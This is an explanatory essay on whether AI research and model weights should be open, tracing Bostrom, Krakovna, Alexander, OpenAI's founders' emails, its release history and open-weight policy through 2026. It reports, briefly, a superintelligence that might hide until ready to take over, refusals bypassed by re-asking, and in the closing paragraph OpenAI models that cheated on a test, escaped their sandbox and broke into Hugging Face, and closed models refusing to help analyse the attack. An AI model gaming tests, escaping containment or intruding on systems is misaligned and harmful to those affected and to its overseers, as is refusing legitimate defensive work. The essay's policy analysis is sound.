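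In a small model of Bostrom's, which he called too simple to be realistic, a group's advantage over a lone researcher grows rapidly with the number of ideas needed to build an AI. Suppose it takes *k* ideas, and each researcher finds any given one at a rate of *r* a year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has a given idea with probability 1 − *e*⁻ʳʸ, and a group of *n* has it with probability 1 − *e*⁻ʳⁿʸ. Since all *k* ideas are needed, the group's advantage is the ratio of the second probability to the first, raised to the power *k*. If *ry* is 0.1 and *n* is 10, the probabilities are about 9.5% and 63%, and the ratio is 6.6. The group is then 6.6 times as likely to succeed if building an AI takes one idea, and about 13,000 times as likely if it takes five.

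If everyone publishes and only the fifth idea is missing, the advantage falls back to 6.6. This is good for anyone who fears Google, but the small outsider who now has a chance could be Dr. Evil. Bostrom reached two conclusions about openness, and neither quite matches what OpenAI's founders promised. If plenty of hardware is available and only one last idea is missing, openness makes it more likely that a small group takes control of the future. If hardware is scarce, openness gives more influence to those who already have wealth and power.

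### Open about what?

Bostrom thought the question of whether AI should be open was too crude, because a developer can share some things and not others. Sharing science and source code makes the race between developers closer. This makes it harder for them to pause for tests and rules out any safety method that makes the AI perform worse. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

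Openness does less harm early on, since old results will have spread by the final stage anyway. A laboratory could therefore start open and close later, but Bostrom pointed out that being open doesn't credibly commit a laboratory to sharing the benefits if it can reverse that choice.

Openness about capabilities would help a government see when to intervene, as Alexander's argument about monopolists requires. But in one simple model that Bostrom cites, developers who can see each other's progress race harder and are less likely to solve the control problem. Bostrom was more favourable to openness about goals and governance. Developers who expect to benefit even if a rival wins have less reason to cut corners, so he suggested that they might own shares in each other's companies.

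He also had a reason to invite outsiders into safety work. Developers get plenty of feedback on whether their AI is capable but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. This partly answers Hibbard's question, because even an honest Dr. Good may be wrong about whether his own AI is safe.

Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, turned this into rules for different kinds of technical material. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) proposed sharing papers and data more freely than code, because researchers need them more and would struggle to rebuild the code from them. Krakovna thought publishing everything needed to run a human-level AI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could start it and it might copy itself across the internet. But developers could still publish the objective function, which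 defines what the AI maximises, so that the public could judge it, and withhold the code that does the maximising.

This compromise is attractive but limited, as Alexander's analogy about contraception shows. Someone who knew that evolution selected animals for reproduction still wouldn't have predicted the pill. Similarly, a published objective may be little help in predicting what an AI trained on it will do. Krakovna also admitted that it is hard to check what a company has really shared.

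Open weights fit awkwardly into her scheme because they are the trained system itself, rather than a recipe or an aim. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can run an open model privately and adapt it, and that its maker can't change or withdraw it. That also means the maker can't monitor misuse or ban a user.

### Waiting for the first disaster

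By August 2026 Alexander was neutral about banning open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* he predicts that open weights probably won't last, but he doesn't want to use political capital to end them. He also gives openness more credit than he did in 2015. He writes that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and that they might determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He thinks people could keep that independence without open weights, but the ways to do so would be fewer and harder.

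Alexander considers a takeover by open models a limited threat because they trail the best closed ones by about six months. He finds human misuse more troubling. Today's AIs don't fit the choice he offered in 2015 between an AI that obeys Dr. Evil and one that obeys nobody. Criminals can already use them, even though nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.

Alexander would still let the danger grow for a while, because he thinks that in politics people hate preparing for a disaster but love reacting to one. He would campaign for early action only when waiting for the first "foreshock" would be too late. He puts superintelligence in that category because one that wanted to take over would hide until it was ready. He would wait on hacking, because he expects it to cause billions of dollars in damage and then a panicked ban, long before the internet collapses.

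This is hard to reconcile with his confidence in 2015 that the government would stop an overly powerful company in time. If governments act only after a shock, a company that gains power quietly may never cause one. By Alexander's own test, an AI-enabled coup calls for preparation in advance.

He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, although it scares him more. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier. In his example, anthrax letters will kill two people instead of one, and the government will respond by banning everything.

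He then gives what he considers the best counterargument, that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that none may occur between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He replies that AI will probably also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking alone should get people's attention. More frequent attacks would help his case less than he suggests. If attempts come at random about once every two years, and the dangerous interval lasts one year, there is a 61% chance that it passes without an attempt. Doubling the frequency still leaves a 37% chance. If an attack did occur, investigators would also have to discover that AI had helped.

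Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that attacks had not yet risen to match the record rate of software patches. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in attacks since September. Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, attribute the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Banning open weights would not stop attackers from using the resellers, who sell access to models that were never released openly.

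Open models can make hacking cheap. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

So far the damage looks more like Alexander's tolerable foreshock than a catastrophe. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers have exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. But the hope that good people with AI will hold off the bad ones looks weaker for now. David Chismon, a senior technical official at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

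Lawmakers have reacted to incidents, as Alexander predicted, but they have not banned open weights. In July, after a hack by an OpenAI model, House members proposed letting the government shut down risky AI (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). But in September, Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models, which *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes as a response to China. In December, the Business Software Alliance was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

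*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would let the US government block dangerous models. The strictest, the draft SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. That would deal with much of the secrecy that Alexander passed over in 2015, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. No such law could recall the open models that criminals have already downloaded, and Chinese companies, which Alexander says make the best open models, could keep publishing new ones.

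## Did the essay influence OpenAI, and does OpenAI's retreat from openness vindicate it?

On 2 January 2016, sixteen days after Alexander posted *Should AI Be Open?*, Demis Hassabis emailed Musk a link to it. Hassabis ran DeepMind, the Google-owned London AI laboratory that OpenAI's founders most wanted to catch. Musk and his colleagues had been praising open source in interviews. Hassabis wrote that openness would not "somehow magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the risk to the world. He cited the essay for some of the reasons and asked for Musk's counterarguments.

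### Fifty-nine minutes

The emails' timestamps are in several time zones. In universal time, Hassabis wrote at 16:12, Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman at 16:18, Sutskever replied at 17:06, and Musk answered him at 17:11. Hassabis's name appears in the copy from the later trial between Musk and OpenAI, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

Sutskever's one-sentence summary of the essay was that if takeoff is hard, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe one. The summary is fair, but it changes two details. Alexander's Dr. Amoral was careless rather than unscrupulous, and Sutskever made the hardware a condition, whereas Alexander simply gave him a supercomputer.

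Sutskever didn't dispute the argument, and wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was definitely the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied only "Yup".

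Sutskever accepted an argument about a hard takeoff, but the policy he proposed, sharing first and closing later, works best in a slow takeoff. Although that order is less harmful than the reverse, as Bostrom also thought, it requires some warning, and a hard takeoff gives almost none. A laboratory that keeps sharing its research until it is visibly close to building advanced AI may already have published most of what Dr. Amoral needs.

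### What the founders had already planned

OpenAI's leaders had considered withholding research before Alexander wrote his essay. On 24 June 2015, Altman suggested to Musk that the people running the laboratory have an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all". On 20 November, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and a reference to that rule in the researchers' employment contracts. Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Alexander's essay, published four weeks after the second message, ended with the hope that OpenAI had some process for holding back dangerous results.

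The founders promised more openness in public than they planned in private, and recruitment helps explain why. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Brockman had already written that the message mainly needed to appeal to researchers, or at least to those they wanted to hire. So Alexander was close to the truth when he guessed that OpenAI was using openness to win over academics and get ahead.

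The essay may still have affected how they described their plans. In March 2016 a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved. Brockman wrote that giving the research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits.

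OpenAI's 2015 plans for sharing research depended on whether a particular piece of work was dangerous. Sutskever's email and Brockman's draft both added that OpenAI would probably share less over time, and both promised to share the benefits of the research even if OpenAI kept the research itself private. Alexander's essay may have influenced these additions. But Sutskever replied 48 minutes after Musk forwarded the essay, which was enough time to read it and write a paragraph but hardly enough to rethink a laboratory's strategy, so he had probably already considered the question.

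The founders didn't change their position on the other main point. Brockman's draft repeated the view that many AIs of about equal ability could keep a bad one in check, though he added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

### Compute changes the plan

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field couldn't build AI because it lacked key ideas, and that massive computer clusters were "very worth getting" but less important. This was close to the view that Alexander has since said he held. Sutskever abandoned that view within a year and a half. In June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly, and estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought human-level AI might need up to $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI (2024)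 published these emails to explain why it had needed a for-profit company.

The cost of compute also created a new argument against openness. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google on its current funding. He added that continuing to publish might make things worse and help Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance almost immediately and run it at a much larger scale.

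Karpathy's argument is nearly the reverse of Alexander's. Alexander feared that publishing research would help a careless developer who was behind, while Karpathy feared that it would help the company already in front. In the worked example, Google's *D* was so small that a published idea was worth more to Google than to anyone else. Karpathy's reason for secrecy would apply even to a harmless technology.

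### The retreat, and the reasons for it

OpenAI announced the change of direction in its Charter of April 2018. It was still publishing most of its AI research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. The Charter does not mention competition as a reason to publish less.

The first well-known case was GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the trained model because of possible malicious uses, and released a much smaller one. A student tried to rebuild the full model with free computing time from Google, but his copy was weaker than even the small version. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November. It said in a later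 submission to the US government that it had seen no significant misuse and so felt confident enough to publish the full weights.

In March 2019, OpenAI created a company that let investors earn a limited return, up to 100 times their money for those in the first round. In his draft announcement, Altman gave the reason that compute and staff would cost many billions of dollars, which OpenAI had been unable to raise as a non-profit.

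GPT-3 followed in June 2020, and this time OpenAI did not release the weights. Developers could send text to the model through an online service, which OpenAI planned to sell to businesses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing the service over open source. The first was that selling the technology helped pay for research. Another was safety. In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, the company said it could cut off harmful users of a service but could not adjust access to an open-source model.

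By March 2023, OpenAI was withholding technical details as well as model weights. Its GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

These decisions are consistent with Alexander's argument, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders had accepted it. A company that cared only about money would also have kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 to itself. GPT-2 is better evidence, because OpenAI had no product to protect in February 2019. Some people called the decision to withhold it a publicity stunt, though, and OpenAI eventually published everything and reported little harm.

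### The partial return

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that rivalled OpenAI's best. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman admitted DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead. Answering questions on Reddit, he wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. According to Tangermann's *Sam Altman Regrets Ditching Open Source*, Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy wasn't the highest priority.

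OpenAI announced an open model in March 2025 and postponed it indefinitely in July over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. On 5 August it released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Altman told Fortune (2025) that he wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible", which is similar to what he said in his 2015 interview.

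The company first tried to find out how much damage the larger model could do. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of biological risk.

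This is much more careful than mailing bomb instructions to every household, and Alexander's Dr. Good might run a test like it. But the test measures only what one team could get out of the model in 2025, and somebody may find a better method later. If that happens, OpenAI will have no way to revoke access, as it acknowledges in the gpt-oss documentation.

OpenAI has supported openness more in its public statements than in its releases. On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that urged lawmakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The signers accept that open weights carry real risks, but maintain that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them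 creates single points of failure. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend and that Anthropic did not.

The letter does not commit anyone to publishing a model. OpenAI lists no open-weight model among its releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026, a period that includes GPT-5.6 and the whole GPT-6 family. In September, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said a model at this level needs stronger safeguards, which the company could not enforce on published copies. It now publishes models it considers fairly safe but not its strongest ones, roughly as Altman and Musk had discussed in 2015.

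### "Yup" in court

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding mission. In reply, OpenAI (2024) published the January 2016 exchange with Hassabis's name blacked out. It argued that Sutskever's email proved Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can). In the main text of the post, OpenAI quoted the email but stopped just before the remark about recruitment.

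The email is good evidence that Musk accepted less sharing of the science, but it is no evidence that he accepted a company that would sell the results. Other emails, however, show that he discussed a for-profit structure in 2017 and wanted majority ownership of it. The email also doesn't settle what OpenAI owed to researchers and donors who had read only the public promise.

The court did not settle these questions either. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

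### Did closing make the race safer?

Even if openness was dangerous and OpenAI came to believe so, its secrecy may not have made anyone safer. Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) explains how this could happen. Hoffman, a writer in the rationalist community, agreed with Alexander that sharing results would help careless developers, but he thought OpenAI was harmful even apart from what it published.

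Hoffman argued that before OpenAI existed, DeepMind had a comfortable lead and could have stopped to check its work if it came close to something dangerous. A close competitor takes that time away. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so if one thinks its rival may release an unsafe AI first, it may skip some of its own tests to finish sooner. The rival notices and hurries too. This can happen even between well-meaning teams that publish nothing.

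In the worked example, founding a second excellent laboratory shortens *L*, the time a rival needs to find the principles, no matter how secretive that laboratory is. OpenAI made it harder for others to join the race when it stopped publishing, but it kept competing.

Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was yet working on anything relevant to superintelligence. If so, he objected that OpenAI was drawing money and talent away from people studying how to control a superintelligence. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy had just given OpenAI the largest grant it had ever made, in return for a board seat. The grant was larger than its recent grants to four organisations concerned with AI risk combined.

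Alexander's main argument depends on DeepMind using its lead for safety. Hassabis clearly took the danger seriously, but Google owned his company, and OpenAI's founders feared what he might do with a lead. DeepMind also had other potential rivals. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, which was separate from DeepMind, had about 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000, compared with OpenAI's 600. A race might well have started without OpenAI, though probably later.

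Alexander later made a similar complaint in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), a response to a statement in which OpenAI defended releasing AI gradually so that society could adapt. He argued that a company that meant this would release one model, wait until people had adjusted and safety researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. Instead, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and it was about to announce GPT-4. The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander thought this was probably an overreaction, but if it was right, safety researchers had eight years instead of twenty.

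By then OpenAI had been keeping its best models private for almost three years, and it hadn't gained a lasting lead. Alexander observed that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months, and that little-known start-ups had matched OpenAI's image generator. If rivals need only months to catch up, secrecy can't give Dr. Good two years for testing. This weakens Alexander's 2015 proposal to let careful researchers get far enough ahead to take their time.

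Alexander still welcomed OpenAI's promises of independent evaluation and its Charter commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The commitment is the best answer to Hoffman in any of OpenAI's documents, but OpenAI decides which rivals qualify. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so it is hard to imagine them handing their work to DeepMind.

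In April 2025, however, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called this a race to the bottom. A company could have good reasons to relax a safeguard that no longer protects anyone, but the clause also lets the essay's Dr. Amoral influence how long Dr. Good tests, even if neither has seen the other's plans.

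Keeping its models closed was probably still safer for OpenAI than publishing them would have been, at least for recent models that can hack. But it has not solved the control problem for OpenAI. In July 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a test broke out of their isolated environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to help analyse the attack, but they refused on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself.
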